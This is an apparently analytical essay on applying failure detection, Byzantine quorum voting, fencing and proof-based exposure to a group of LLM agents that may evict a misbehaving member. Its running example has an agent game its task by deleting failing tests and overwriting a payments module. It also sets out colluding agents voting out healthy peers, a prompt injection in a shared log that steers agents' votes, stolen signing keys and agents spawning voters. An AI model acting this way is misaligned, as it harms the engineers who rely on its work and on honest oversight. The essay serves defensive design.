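Waiting helps because failures often come in groups. If one machine hosts D, E and F and loses power, alerts about D may arrive first. A protocol that handles each failure separately would remove D, move its tasks to E, then remove E and move them all again. Rapid would wait until enough alerts about E and F had also arrived, then remove all three together.

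Suresh and colleagues tested Rapid on 1,000 processes against ZooKeeper, a service that keeps the membership list on a few central machines, and Memberlist, HashiCorp's version of SWIM. When ten processes crashed, Rapid removed all ten in one step, though about ten seconds later than Memberlist. When ten processes lost all incoming messages for 20 seconds out of every 40, Rapid removed exactly those ten, while ZooKeeper did not react and Memberlist kept changing its list without removing all ten. In a separate test, a third system, Akka Cluster, removed healthy processes after conflicting rumours spread.

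Rapid was also tested in a data platform where one server orders all transactions. The test cut the connection between this server and one other, leaving both running. The platform's original detector repeatedly removed the ordering server and added it back, and throughput fell by 32%. Rapid never received enough alerts about the server to remove it, so work continued without interruption.

Rapid's high threshold protects members less than it seems to. If a member stays in the unsettled range for too long, its remaining observers repeat the existing alerts until the count reaches nine. Three persistent alerts out of ten can be enough to remove a member that the other seven observers can reach. Suresh and colleagues count such a member as faulty, so by their definition removing it isn't a mistake. But for an agent doing good work over a bad connection, the effect is the same as a false eviction.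 The agent also gets no chance to reply, because observers can't withdraw an alert.

### When a suspicion should lead to eviction

Many suspicions don't require removing anyone. Schiper's *Failure Detection vs Group Membership in Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems* distinguishes two reasons for B to suspect E. B may be waiting for something from E, or holding something for E that E doesn't collect.

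If B is waiting for E's test results, it can ask F to run the tests instead. E can stay on the list, and if it was only slow, the group has wasted one test run. Evicting a healthy E by mistake would waste more work, because E would have to stop, rejoin and copy the group's current state. Schiper argues that this kind of suspicion should never lead to exclusion.

In the other case, B must keep each message to E until E confirms it, in case B has to resend it. If E has crashed, B will eventually run out of space. B can't safely delete the messages while E may still be running, so it has to stop work or have E removed for good. Schiper would remove E only when the space runs out, which gives a slow member as long as possible to recover.

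LLM agents rarely fill a disk with messages. But if E is the only agent allowed to write to the payments database, the group again needs to be sure that E has stopped, or at least can no longer reach the database, before another agent takes over.

### Fencing and mutual shutdown

Fencing gives the group that certainty. Red Hat's *Fencing* defines it as making a machine unable to run its services, even when the machine does not respond to commands. The most common method is to cut the machine's power. Another is to cut its access to something it needs, such as the network or a shared disk. Engineers also call fencing STONITH, short for "shoot the other node in the head", where a node is one machine in the group.

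Falcon, the system by Leners and colleagues, kills a suspect to make its report of a failure true. It uses each layer to kill the one above. For example, the operating system kills a program that doesn't respond, so the program doesn't have to cooperate. Falcon also has to be in contact with the machine before it reports a failure. If the network splits, it waits for the connection to return, because it can't confirm that anything on the other side has stopped.

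Many other systems can cut off a machine through a separate network even when the main one is down. This keeps the work going after a split, but it causes a problem if two machines can each shut the other down. When the link between them fails, both are healthy, but each concludes that the other has crashed and orders it shut down. *Stonith & two nodes cluster* (Digimer, 2014) gives "the fast node" as the short answer to which one survives. If both orders get through, both machines go down. SUSE's *Preventing a Fence Race in Split Brain (COROSYNC,PACEMAKER)* notes that the data stay intact but all services are lost.

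The two machines can also take turns. Alteeve's *Fence Loop* describes how:

1. The link fails, and node 1 shuts down node 2 first.
2. Node 2 restarts, can't reach node 1, and shuts it down.
3. Node 1 restarts, can't reach node 2, and shuts it down.

Two machines that lose the network link between them can keep restarting each other until somebody repairs the link or intervenes. Heinz (2010), in *how do I avoid infinite reboot cycles*, reported this after unplugging one machine's network cables as a test. The first machine to go down was not always the one he had unplugged.

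One remedy for simultaneous shutdown is a delay. Digimer suggests making one machine wait 15 seconds before it acts, to give the other a head start, while SUSE suggests a random delay. Neither method identifies the faulty machine, and SUSE says that two machines on their own have no way to do so. The fixed delay always favours the same machine, even when that machine has the broken connection. The loop needs a different remedy, such as preventing a restarted machine from acting until it has contacted the other.

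Red Hat's *How can I avoid fencing loops with 2 node clusters* states that fencing loops don't affect groups of three or more. Such groups normally require a majority before any member can act, and a machine that has just restarted alone doesn't have one. If a network failure separated A, B and C from the other four agents, only the four could shut anyone down, so the two sides could not shut each other down. A, B and C might still be evicted even if all three were healthy.

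The protection comes from the majority rule, so a larger group without that rule isn't protected. If any one of the seven agents could shut down any other, B and C could still shut each other down after losing contact. If the platform also restarted them automatically, they could keep shutting each other down.

### Why removal does not guarantee agreement

Under the earlier theorem, a group may never reach a decision because a silent member may only be slow and could later resume. The power to kill slow members might therefore seem to solve the problem.

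Chandra, Hadzilacos, Toueg and Charron-Bost proved in *On the impossibility of group membership* (1996) that no protocol can guarantee primary-partition membership, in which the group maintains a single agreed list of its members, in an asynchronous system where members may crash. This holds even if the protocol may remove or kill healthy members that others wrongly suspect. The example of the two machines that shut each other down suggests why. Killing a member makes the decision final, but the group must first agree on which member to kill, and that is as hard as any other joint decision.

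Designers therefore have to weaken the guarantee or assume more about the system. SWIM gives up the single list, so B may count E as a member for a while after C has removed it. Rapid keeps the single list, but assumes a known limit on message delays between working members and guarantees its results only once conditions have settled. Schiper builds membership on consensus. Each member proposes the current list without those it suspects, and the group picks one proposal. Removal then requires whatever consensus requires, including a majority of working members. *On the Possibility of Group Membership Protocols* (Franceschetti and Bruck, 2000) weakens the definition of the problem and gives an algorithm for the weaker version.

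For the seven agents, differing lists would matter most if members could vote on decisions. If A to D had removed E but F and G had not heard, F and G might count E's vote when the others did not. A supervisor with the only official list would avoid such conflicts, but nobody could change the list while the supervisor was down. Rapid has a version that keeps the list on three machines, so that changes can continue if one fails.

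### Using the safeguards for LLM agents

The company could copy SWIM's rule that an accused member may reply before the group removes it. In SWIM, the member is accused of not responding, so any reply disproves the accusation. G answers every message but does bad work, so a reply from it proves very little. The company would need evidence that a harmful agent could not easily produce, such as the original tests passing on a machine that G can't change. The accused must also have enough time to reply, because an agent in the middle of a long test run may be unable to explain its work until the run ends.

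SWIM treats a suspected member as a full member until the suspicion period ends. That is reasonable for a member that has gone silent, but G could use the time to overwrite the payments module again. The company should withdraw G's write access first and then hear its explanation.

Requiring several observers to agree works only if their mistakes are mostly independent. Suppose the company evicts one of its 100 agents only when three observers report a failure in the same minute, each with a false alarm rate of one in 10,000. If their mistakes were independent, the company would make one false eviction in about 19,000 years. If one false alarm in ten had a cause that misled all three observers, the company would make 1.4 false evictions a day, and about 30% of its evictions would be wrong. Observers that run on the same model may well be misled by the same causes.

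Each observer also needs its own evidence. Rapid's observers test the connection themselves, and Lifeguard shortens the wait only for suspicions that arise independently. If B writes in the message channel that G is destroying the code, and C and D agree after reading it, the company has only one independent observation. It could ask C and D to examine the code before they see B's complaint. Even then, the method assumes that observers report honestly, and a group that can't rely on this needs the stricter voting rules designed for lying members.

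Lifeguard's self-check depends on a sign that the accuser is in trouble. For an LLM agent, one such sign might be a run of accusations against different peers. If B reports within an hour that C, D and F have all broken the build, B's own copy of the code may be out of date. The harness could then require more evidence from B before passing on its next complaint. This would catch faults that affect much of B's work but miss a single confident misunderstanding, such as B not knowing that the engineers had asked G to delete those tests. The harness also needs to find out which of B's past accusations were wrong, which is more likely if the accused agents are still there to answer them.

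## Removal by quorum when some voters lie

Suppose the seven agents vote on whether to remove G, and up to two of them have Byzantine faults, meaning they may lie about their votes or stay silent. A simple majority is enough for consensus when members can only crash, but not when some of them can lie.

### The overlap between quorums

Under a majority rule, four of the seven votes decide. If F lies, it can tell A, B and C that it votes to remove G, and tell D, E and G that it votes to keep G. While the network between the two sides is slow, each side counts four votes and acts on them. A, B and C now list six members, while D, E and G still list seven. Everyone except F followed the rule, but the lists conflict because the only member in both majorities lied.

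This can't happen if every two quorums share at least one honest member, because an honest member never votes for two conflicting lists. Let *n* be the number of members, *f* the number that may lie and *q* the size of a quorum. Two quorums share at least 2*q* − *n* members. As *f* of these may be liars, the overlap has to be larger than *f*:

2*q* − *n* > *f*.

The group must also be able to decide when the liars don't answer, so a quorum can't be larger than the number of honest members:

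*q* ≤ *n* − *f*.

Both conditions can hold only if

*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

With seven members and two liars, *q* must be at least five to satisfy the first condition and at most five to satisfy the second. Two quorums of five share at least three members, so at least one of those is honest. If the group required six votes, two silent liars could block every decision. In general, a group of 3*f* + 1 members needs quorums of 2*f* + 1.

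| Members | Liars tolerated | Smallest safe quorum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 |

The bound goes back to *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which gave Byzantine faults their name. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) derives it for a service that runs as several identical copies, or replicas. Since *f* of the *n* replicas may never reply, the service must be able to proceed after *n* − *f* replies. But the silent replicas may be honest and slow, in which case *f* of the replies it received could be lies. The honest replies are sure to outnumber the lies only if *n* − 2*f* > *f*, so *n* must again be at least 3*f* + 1.

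Their protocol never produces contradictory decisions, however slow the network is. But the theorem of Fischer and colleagues still applies to it, so it guarantees progress only if message delays don't grow indefinitely.

### Accusing a member and agreeing on the new list

The group has to decide whether to remove G and agree on who the members are afterwards, and these decisions need different numbers of votes. Removing G takes three votes, or *f* + 1, because at most two agents can lie, so at least one of the three accusers is honest. The new membership list needs five signatures, or 2*f* + 1. Three signatures would not prevent a conflicting list, since two sets of three may have no member in common.

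Castro and Liskov use the same two numbers. With seven replicas, each one carries out a request only after five have committed to the request's place in the order. The client that sent the request accepts a result once three replicas have reported it.

*A secure group membership protocol* (Reiter, 1996) applied these ideas to removing members. Its protocol keeps the correct members in control of the list as long as fewer than a third of the group lie or fail. It is part of Rampart, a toolkit for services that have to stay correct after an attacker has taken over some of their servers. *Secure Agreement Protocols* (Reiter, 1994) summarises the rules. The group moves through a series of numbered lists, each adding or removing one member, and more than two-thirds of the members on every list must be honest. If at least ⌊(*n* − 1)/3⌋ + 1 honest members (three in a group of seven) keep asking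 for someone's removal, that member will eventually be removed.

Accusations from three of the five honest members are enough to remove G, so the other two must accept its removal even if they would have kept it. When they sign the new list, they confirm that the accusations met the rule, whether or not they agree with them.

Adding members could raise the number of votes needed to remove an agent. If the group grew from seven to ten while three agents were trying to remove G, they would need a fourth. Reiter therefore lets honest members delay additions until the removal is complete. This matters for LLM agents, which can start new agents in seconds. If G's sub-agents became voting members as soon as they started, G could quickly outvote everyone else.

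Rampart also removes members that don't respond, so it can still evict honest ones. Liars can't cause this with their votes alone, but an attacker who can delay messages between honest members might.

The guarantee that at least one of three accusers is honest is also limited, because an honest agent can be wrong. If B is honest but believes two liars who accuse E, then E has three accusers.

### What a false eviction does to the guarantee

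The bound must still hold after every eviction. Suppose the seven agents include two liars and the group removes E, which is healthy. Six members remain, two of them liars, but a group needs seven members to tolerate two liars. With a quorum of four, two quorums might share only the two liars, who could help approve conflicting lists. With a quorum of five, the liars could block every decision by staying silent, because only four honest members remain.

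Removing a liar does no such harm. It leaves six members with one liar, and tolerating one liar takes only four. The safety margin can be written as

*n* − (3*f* + 1),

where *f* is now the number of liars actually present. Each false eviction lowers the margin by one, and each correct eviction raises it by two. Seven members with two liars have a margin of zero, so the first false eviction breaks the guarantee. If the group removes one of the liars first, it can survive two false evictions, but not a third. The members can't calculate this margin themselves, because they don't know how many liars there are.

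Castro and Liskov describe how an attacker could exploit this in Rampart and in SecureRing, a similar system. The attacker takes over one member and has it behave perfectly. The attacker then slows down healthy members, or the messages between them, until the others exclude enough of them. Among the seven agents, an attacker who controlled only F would need four exclusions, leaving F as one of three members.

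Castro and Liskov's protocol never excludes a replica. If the leading replica appears to have failed, the next one takes over and the old leader remains a member. A false suspicion therefore only changes the leader. The group can keep a faulty replica because all the replicas do the same work, so the correct ones outvote it.

The seven agents do different jobs, and a vote against G's version of the payments module doesn't undo the damage that version has already caused. But Castro and Liskov treat the clients of their service differently from its replicas. Any number of clients may misbehave, and the service limits the damage by checking each client's permissions and revoking access when necessary. The company could treat the seven agents as clients and have a few separate programs keep the list of permissions. Revoking G's access would then leave the number of voters unchanged, so even a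 mistaken revocation would not weaken the guarantee. The programs would still need grounds for revoking G's access.

### Choosing the number of votes

Suppose the agents in a group of *n* = 7 vote on removals, the accused has no vote, and removal takes *t* votes from the other six. Then *t* colluding agents can force a removal, and *n* − *t* agents can block it by refusing, because only *t* − 1 votes remain in favour. If *t* rises by one, forcing a removal takes one more agent and blocking it takes one fewer.

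If two of the seven may lie, *t* has to be at least three, or the two liars could remove anyone. It also can't be more than five, because if G is one of the liars and the other refuses to vote against it, only five votes are left to remove it.

Honest agents also make mistakes. Suppose the accused is healthy, both liars vote to remove it, and each of the four honest voters has a 10% chance of wrongly agreeing with them. At *t* = 3, the liars need only one such mistake, and the chance of at least one is

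1 − 0.9⁴ = 34.4%.

At *t* = 5, three of the four honest voters have to be wrong, which has a probability of

4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 + 0.1⁴ = 0.37%.

The same calculation works for the opposite error. Suppose the accused is one of the liars, the other liar defends it, and each of the five honest voters has a 10% chance of missing the problem.

| Votes needed (*t*) | Colluders who can force a removal | Refusals that can block one | Healthy agent removed | Liar kept |
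|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 100% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 34.4% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5.2% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 0.37% | 41% |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 0.01% | 100% |

The liars cause most of the wrongful removals when three votes are enough to remove an agent. If all six voters were honest and each erred 10% of the time, at least three would vote against a healthy agent in only 1.6% of cases. These figures assume that honest voters err independently, which may not be true of agents that share a model.

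The best threshold depends on how often accused agents are harmful and how much damage each kind of error does. Suppose again that keeping a harmful agent does nine times as much damage as losing a healthy one. If one in ten accused agents is harmful, requiring four votes minimizes the expected damage, at about 12% of the damage from losing a healthy agent, compared with 32% for three votes and 37% for five. But if half of the accused are harmful, three votes is better than four. A group with no safety margin has a reason to require more votes than this, since evicting a healthy agent would also end its guarantee against liars.

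Even if four accusations are enough to remove G, five members must still sign the list that leaves G out.

### Suspension while the votes come in

G can do damage while the group waits for several accusers. *Flexible Intrusion Tolerant Group Membership Protocol* (Subraveti, Tanaraksiritavorn and Mishra, 2004) reports that a third of a group took significantly longer to suspect a compromised member than the first member did. Rampart and similar systems left the compromised member in place during that interval.

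Their solution is a form of isolation. In the seven-agent group it would work as follows:

1. B suspects G and reports it to the member that currently leads the group. The lead passes from one member to the next in a fixed order.
2. If the leader agrees, it suspends G, and the others discard any messages from G.
3. The group carries on working while the leader collects the other members' views.
4. If more than a third of the members agree with the suspicion, the procedure for removing G begins. If the leader can't gather enough evidence, it reinstates G.

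If the leader doesn't respond to B's report in time, B's detector marks the leader as a suspect too, so a harmful leader can't protect G by ignoring reports.

A lying leader needs less support to suspend a healthy agent than to evict it, so suspension makes it easier for liars to silence an agent temporarily. But suspension is much safer than eviction for the voting guarantee, provided that the group still counts the suspended agent as one of seven and still requires five signatures. Any two quorums then overlap as before, so conflicting lists remain impossible. The two liars could still stall the group by refusing to sign, because only four honest members can sign until the group reinstates the suspended agent.

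### Proof instead of opinion

Everything so far has relied on counting opinions. If B could prove that G had misbehaved, the number of accusers would no longer matter, because every honest member could check the proof and reach the same conclusion.

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system that works this way. It distinguishes between suspected and exposed members. A member suspects another that hasn't acknowledged a message or answered a request, and drops the suspicion once the other does. A member exposes another only with evidence that anyone can verify. Under the system's assumptions, no correct member ever exposes another correct one, and no correct member stays under suspicion forever.

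The evidence comes from logs that each member keeps of everything it sends and receives. Every entry includes a hash, a short code computed from that entry and the previous entry's hash, so changing an old entry would change every later hash. When B sends G a message, B records it and attaches a signed copy of its latest hash. G records the message and returns a signed hash of its own. Each now holds a signed hash of the other's log, so neither can later deny the exchange without contradicting a hash it signed.

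G might keep two logs, one to show B and another to show C. Each member has witnesses, other members that collect its signed hashes and check that they all belong to a single log. If two of G's signed hashes can't belong to the same log, together they prove that G cheated.

The witnesses also check whether G followed its program. They load a saved snapshot of G's state into their own copy of G's software and feed that copy the inputs from the log. If the copy's outputs differ from those G recorded, G must have deviated from its program.

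Each agent needs only one honest witness, so with at most two liars among the seven agents, two witnesses per agent would be enough, because at most one of a lying agent's witnesses could also be a liar. Liars cannot expose a healthy agent, however many there are, whereas three could vote one out if *t* were three. The number of messages needed to check every member fully grows with the square of the membership, but Haeberlen and colleagues found full checking practical for up to hundreds of members.

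The method has limits even for ordinary software. It detects a fault only after it has affected a correct member, so it isn't enough to prevent irreversible acts such as deleting every copy of a file. It also can't tell whether a member reported outside events truthfully. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Finally, it enforces only the written protocol, so if a shared storage system lets users choose how much space to contribute, the method doesn't treat a user who contributes none as faulty.

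### Slashing on Ethereum

Ethereum, a blockchain, removes participants and takes some of their money based on proof of misconduct, rather than a vote by other participants on whether they seem untrustworthy. Its validators, the programs that vote on which blocks belong to the chain, each deposit at least 32 ETH, Ethereum's currency. If a validator signs certain contradictory votes, another can report it. eth2book's *Part 2* explains that the penalty, called slashing, takes effect once a block includes the evidence and the network confirms it.

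Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum* lists three offences, including voting for two different blocks at the same point in the chain and casting a surround vote, where one vote's span of blocks encloses another's. Two signed messages are enough to prove either of these.

The initial penalty is now small. Ethereum's *beacon chain* specification sets it at 1/4,096 of the validator's effective balance, or about 0.0078 ETH for a balance of 32 ETH and 0.5 ETH for the maximum balance of 2,048 ETH. Until the Pectra upgrade it was 1/32, or 1 ETH on a balance of 32 ETH, and older guides give that figure. According to Figment's *Beyond the Basics*, the validator then takes 36 days to leave the system and loses about 0.05 ETH more for the votes it misses.

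A further penalty follows on day 18 and depends on how many others offended. Chorus One's *Ethereum’s Pectra Upgrade* describes it as proportional to the offenders' share of all deposits, with a multiplier of three. Each offender loses about 3% of its balance if offenders hold 1% of all deposits, and its whole balance if they hold a third. The Byzantine bound also fails at a third, so the penalty reaches its maximum when the offenders could have broken the system. A lone offender, whose contradiction may well be an accident, loses its place but little of its balance.

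The penalties for silence are milder. A validator that misses a vote loses roughly what it would have earned by voting, and it keeps its place. If too many validators are absent for the network to finalise blocks, a harsher rule called the inactivity leak drains their deposits until the remaining voters hold two-thirds of the total. Absent validators gradually lose voting power under this rule, but their silence isn't treated as proof that they lied.

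### What can be proved about an LLM agent

LLM agents can use proof of contradictory votes almost unchanged. Each vote would be either "remove" or "keep", and the harness would sign it together with the proposal number. If A holds F's signed "remove" on proposal 12 and D holds F's signed "keep" on the same proposal, the two votes prove that F's key signed contradictory answers. This requires a fixed format. If G tells B that it is tidying the tests and tells C that it is speeding them up, both statements may be true, and a vote would have to settle whether G was lying.

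The agents also must not be able to read the signing keys. An agent that could read B's key could forge proof against B. This is a realistic risk if agents have administrator access to a shared machine, as they did in Anthropic's experiment with three rivals.

Even genuine evidence shows only what a key signed. If E is restarted from saved state, it might vote again on the same proposal and sign the opposite answer, just as it might issue the same refund twice. Every peer would then have valid proof that E contradicted itself, although E never tried to deceive anyone. To prevent this, the harness needs to keep a record of past votes that survives a restart, and refuse to sign a second answer to the same proposal.

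PeerReview's replay is harder to apply to LLM agents because it requires members to be deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same outputs. An LLM usually picks its words partly at random, so a healthy agent could fail the test by phrasing a message differently on the second run. The provider may also have changed the model between runs. Castro and Liskov's protocol requires determinism too, so seven copies of an LLM agent could not rely on comparing their answers word for word.

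Replay could still cover part of an agent. Haeberlen and colleagues divide each member into a part that witnesses check and a part that they don't. The company could put the model in the unchecked part and treat its text as an input to the harness. Witnesses could then verify that the harness carried out the tool calls in the model's text, stayed within its permissions and ran the tests before each change. This would expose a tampered-with harness but not a bad decision by the model, which is the problem with G.

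G may not have broken a rule. Its task was to make the tests run faster, and deleting tests achieves that. The company could write a rule that no agent may delete a failing test without an engineer's signed approval. G's signed change, with no approval in the official record, would then prove a violation. Rules like this work for misconduct that the company can anticipate and describe precisely. The company would still need a vote or a trusted decision-maker to judge whether a rewrite of the payments module is bad enough to justify removing its author.

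### The classical bound in a design for agents

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) applies the Byzantine bound to agents that run a large company's computer systems. In this design, AAM/5C, agents that depend on one another must agree by the quorum rule derived above before they act. The book is conceptual and reports no measurements. Its target of reaching agreement within half a second, for example, is a goal for future tests. The formal description of the voting procedure is also incomplete, and Goujon leaves open how the procedure would recover from a period of network delays.

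An agent in AAM/5C negotiates only with the agents it directly depends on. Goujon cites a study of Meta's systems in which a typical service called four others, and infers that a typical vote would involve about five peers. A group of five can tolerate one liar, but a group of fewer than four can't tolerate any. The same limits would apply if the company let only the agents affected by G's work decide about it. B, C, D and G make a group of four, which could agree on a list despite one liar. If G is the liar, all three of the others have to be honest and take part.

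The bound also assumes a fixed limit on the number of liars. Castro and Liskov assume that members fail independently, and suggest giving each one different software, a different password and a different administrator. LLM agents may instead infect one another through their messages. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how one compromised sub-agent can pass malicious instructions to peers that trust it, until the attacker controls the whole network. A group that started with two liars could have four by the time it voted.

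Goujon tries to limit this by restricting who can vote. Each voter has to prove its identity with a valid key and must not be on a quarantine list. The design also has to cap the share of voters that one attacker can control, so an agent can't qualify by giving itself the required attributes. The security layer maintains the quarantine list, so the peers don't have the final say over who may vote.

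Even after the peers agree, an agent can carry out an action only if a separate enforcement point finds a valid authorisation for it, issued under a signed policy. If liars exceeded the bound, they could disrupt the agents' cooperation or produce conflicting agreements, but they could not authorise an action by voting for it. For the seven agents, a vote to evict G would therefore be a request to whoever controls G's permissions. A corrupted vote could then do less harm, but that party would hold much of the shutdown authority.

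## Collusive removal and voters that err together

In a collusive removal, members act together to remove a healthy agent. If removal takes three votes, two liars in a group of seven need one more, which could come from a third liar, a false identity, or an honest agent they have misled.

Chan, Gligor and colleagues (2005), in *On the Distribution and Revocation of Cryptographic Keys in Sensor Networks*, call the tactic a revocation attack because the attacker uses the group's own removal procedure against healthy members. The colluders don't have to break any of its rules. If removal takes *t* votes, *t* undetected colluders voting out a healthy member look exactly like *t* honest members voting out a bad one.

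### Where collusion begins

Voters make an honest mistake when they remove an agent they wrongly believe is harmful. This is hard to distinguish from collusion when they also planned the vote together. Suppose E reviews the other agents' changes and rejects many of them, and B, C and D agree in private to vote it out. If they took the rejections as a sign that E was faulty, they made an honest mistake, even though they discussed it first. If they knew that E was working properly but found it inconvenient, they colluded, even if they expected the project to go faster without it.

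One agent can commit slander without help from others. F might falsely tell B, C and D that E leaked a password, and all three might believe it and vote to remove E. But suppose C notices that F's evidence is false and votes against E anyway, because removing E would free a test server that C needs. C and F never made a plan, but both knowingly helped to remove a healthy agent. It makes sense to count this as collusion, because the group now has two members whose votes it can't trust.

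A correlated error is a mistake that several agents make together because they share a model, data or inputs. Suppose someone plants a false report that E has been hacked, with an instruction for all agents to vote to remove it, in a log file that every agent reads. B, C and D obey. The person who planted the report intended the removal, but the three voters had no plan and didn't know that E was healthy, so they made a correlated error. Their votes still do as much damage as three lies, and any limit on the number of liars has to allow for them.

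The distinction matters more after the removal. If the engineers evicted B, C and D as colluders, they would lose three more healthy agents and leave the message in place for the replacements to read. If the agents are LLMs, the engineers can first test whether the message changed B's vote by restoring B's saved context without it and asking for the vote several times. The test is weaker against a colluder that recognises it and changes its answer.

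### How a coalition gets the votes it lacks

Much of the research on voting members out comes from sensor networks, which are networks of small radio devices that take measurements over an area. The devices often lie unattended, so an attacker can pick some up and copy the secret keys they use to identify themselves. Moore's *A Collusion Attack on Pairwise Key Predistribution Schemes for Distributed Sensor Networks* describes how captured devices could swap keys, so that each can pose as the others to different neighbours. The attack resembles a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many members. In a simulation of 1,000 devices, an attacker with 2% of them controlled 27% of their neighbours' communication channels, and one with 5% controlled about half. If a scheme used these keys to identify voters, the attacker with 5% of the devices could cast about half the votes.

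Moore's attack uses only genuine identities, so checking that each key is valid would not reveal it. If F could read D's and E's keys on a shared machine, it could cast three votes by itself. To prevent this, the platform would have to tie each key to one harness and reject votes that come from anywhere else.

Colluders can also win honest votes by framing the accused. F and G might break a shared test just after E submits a change, so that E appears responsible. Chan and colleagues describe a form of collusive removal that needs no votes. In their network, a central station removes devices with too few working links, so captured devices could get a healthy one removed by refusing to connect to it. They consider this inefficient because the attacker would need to control or disable much of the neighbourhood. It would be easier in a small team, where E might depend on only two peers.

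Finally, a coalition can remove honest members one at a time, because each eviction may lower the number of votes needed for the next. Suppose F and G collude and the accused cannot vote. The table compares a majority rule with Reiter's rule, which requires accusations from ⌊(*n* − 1)/3⌋ + 1 members.

| Members left | Reiter's rule: votes needed | Honest votes F and G must win | Majority rule: votes needed | Honest votes F and G must win |
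|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Under Reiter's rule, F and G need only one mistaken vote to take over. Once they have removed A, they can accuse B, C, D and E in turn, and the honest members have to accept each removal because it meets the rule. Reiter's guarantee no longer holds by then, because a group of six can't tolerate two liars. Under the majority rule, F and G would need six mistaken votes over four removals to take over.

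One mistaken vote is not hard to get. If each honest voter errs 10% of the time, an accusation by both colluders succeeds in 34.4% of cases when removal takes three votes. If F and G accuse all five honest agents in turn, and the errors are independent, at least one accusation succeeds with a probability of

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%.

The company could keep the threshold at three votes however many agents remain. F and G would then need an honest agent to vote with them by mistake for every removal, and they could never remove the last honest agent, because only the two of them would be left to vote. But once the group had shrunk to A, B, F and G, the honest agents couldn't remove F either, since they would need G's vote. It would be safer for the engineers to review each removal, or to bring the group back to seven agents, before the next vote.

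### Limits on accusing and the cost of doing it

In an earlier sensor-network scheme by Chan and colleagues, votes never expired. If a healthy device received one mistaken vote a month and removal took three, the network would remove it within about three months. Chan and colleagues therefore divided voting into sessions. The first vote against a device starts a timer, and if fewer than *t* votes arrive before it runs out, those votes expire. A device that detects a problem votes in the current session and again in the next, in case its first vote comes too late to be counted with the others. Devices can then vote on weak evidence, because occasional false alarms no longer add up to a removal.

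They also limited how many members a coalition can remove. Each device carries its votes in locked form and can use one only after the target has given it a code, which happens when the two connect as neighbours. If *c* captured devices have at most *d* neighbours each, they have at most *cd* usable votes in a session and can remove at most

*cd* / *t*

devices. For example, ten captured devices with 20 neighbours each could remove no more than 40 if removal took five votes.

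All seven agents are neighbours in this sense, so the company would need another limit, such as giving each agent a few votes that only an engineer can renew. If removal took three votes and each agent had two, three colluders could remove only two of the four honest agents. Honest agents would have the same limit, though, and if they used their votes on false alarms, they would have none left when G started deleting tests.

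Chan and colleagues also let devices start a vote only over events that the target's whole neighbourhood can observe. Similarly, the agents might accept an accusation only if it cites a repository change that everyone can inspect. If a device keeps starting votes that fail, its neighbours report it to a central base station, which can remove it. The scheme also assumes that a central mechanism deals with false identities. Even this design for removal by peers therefore relies on a trusted authority to deal with abuse.

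The accuser alone bears the burden of accusing a peer, while everyone benefits if the accusation succeeds. *Revocation Games in Ephemeral Networks* (Raya, Manshaei and colleagues, 2008) studied this effect in networks of cars that exchange radio messages as they pass. An attacker might send a false warning of ice to clear the road for itself. A car that detects the lie can do nothing, vote against the sender, or give up its own identity to cancel the sender's immediately.

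Suppose three cars take turns choosing whether to act against an attacker, and removal takes two votes. The attack does each car a fixed amount of harm, which is worse than the burden of voting but not as bad as losing an identity. The first car does best by doing nothing, because the other two will then find it worthwhile to vote. In a larger group, the decision falls to the last cars that can still bring about the removal. In simulation, the fixed-harm version removed nobody, because those cars had driven out of range before their turn. If the harm grows with each turn, cars do better by acting early, so Raya and colleagues built their protocol on that assumption. A group of agents could have the same problem if reporting a peer takes time that an agent needs for its own task, and that agent expects others to report the peer instead.

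Raya and colleagues also derived the best number of votes, *n*, against *M* colluding attackers. Each extra vote gives an attacker one more turn to do damage, while the colluders can remove at most *M*/*n* healthy cars. The total cost is

*n* + *M*/*n*,

which is lowest when *n* = √*M*, provided that enough cars can detect the attack. Against nine colluders the best number is three, even though the nine could then remove three healthy cars.

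Raya and colleagues compared this approach with a fixed rule of five votes in a simulation of 303 cars in Manhattan. One vote was usually the best number. The fixed rule removed few healthy cars when attackers were rare, but it was slower, and its total cost rose faster as the attackers' share grew. The simulated attackers all colluded, but none chose their moves strategically, a case the researchers left for future work.

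For seven agents with two colluders, the formula gives a threshold of one or two votes, which would let the colluders remove anyone. This is acceptable in this network because a wrongful removal does little harm. The car can take a new identity, the removal is temporary, and a central authority makes the final decision. A low threshold therefore suits temporary isolation, but eviction should require a stricter procedure.

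*Optimal Revocations in Ephemeral Networks*, by Bilogrevic, Manshaei and colleagues, later added incentives that guarantee the removal of malicious members even if they collude. This is different from guaranteeing that healthy members are protected against colluding accusers.

### When the voters share a model

Colluders have to coordinate, but copies of one model can all be wrong without coordinating. In the earlier example, six honest voters judge a healthy agent, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least three of them are wrong in only 1.6% of cases. If their errors are fully correlated, all six are wrong in the same 10% of cases, so the healthy agent has a 10% risk of removal whether the group requires one vote or six.

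Real voters probably fall in between. Suppose the six make one shared judgement in half of all cases and judge separately in the other half. The correlation between any two voters' errors is then 0.5.

| Votes needed | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Fully correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | 11% | 11% | 10% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 5.8% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.13% | 5.1% | 10% |
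| 5 | 0.006% | 5.0% | 10% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 5.0% | 10% |

Raising the threshold from three votes to five cuts the risk nearly 300-fold if the errors are independent, but only from 5.8% to 5.0% at a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, the shared judgements alone cause a 5% risk that no threshold can remove. Correlation lowers the risk if one vote is enough, because it gives the group fewer separate chances to make a mistake.

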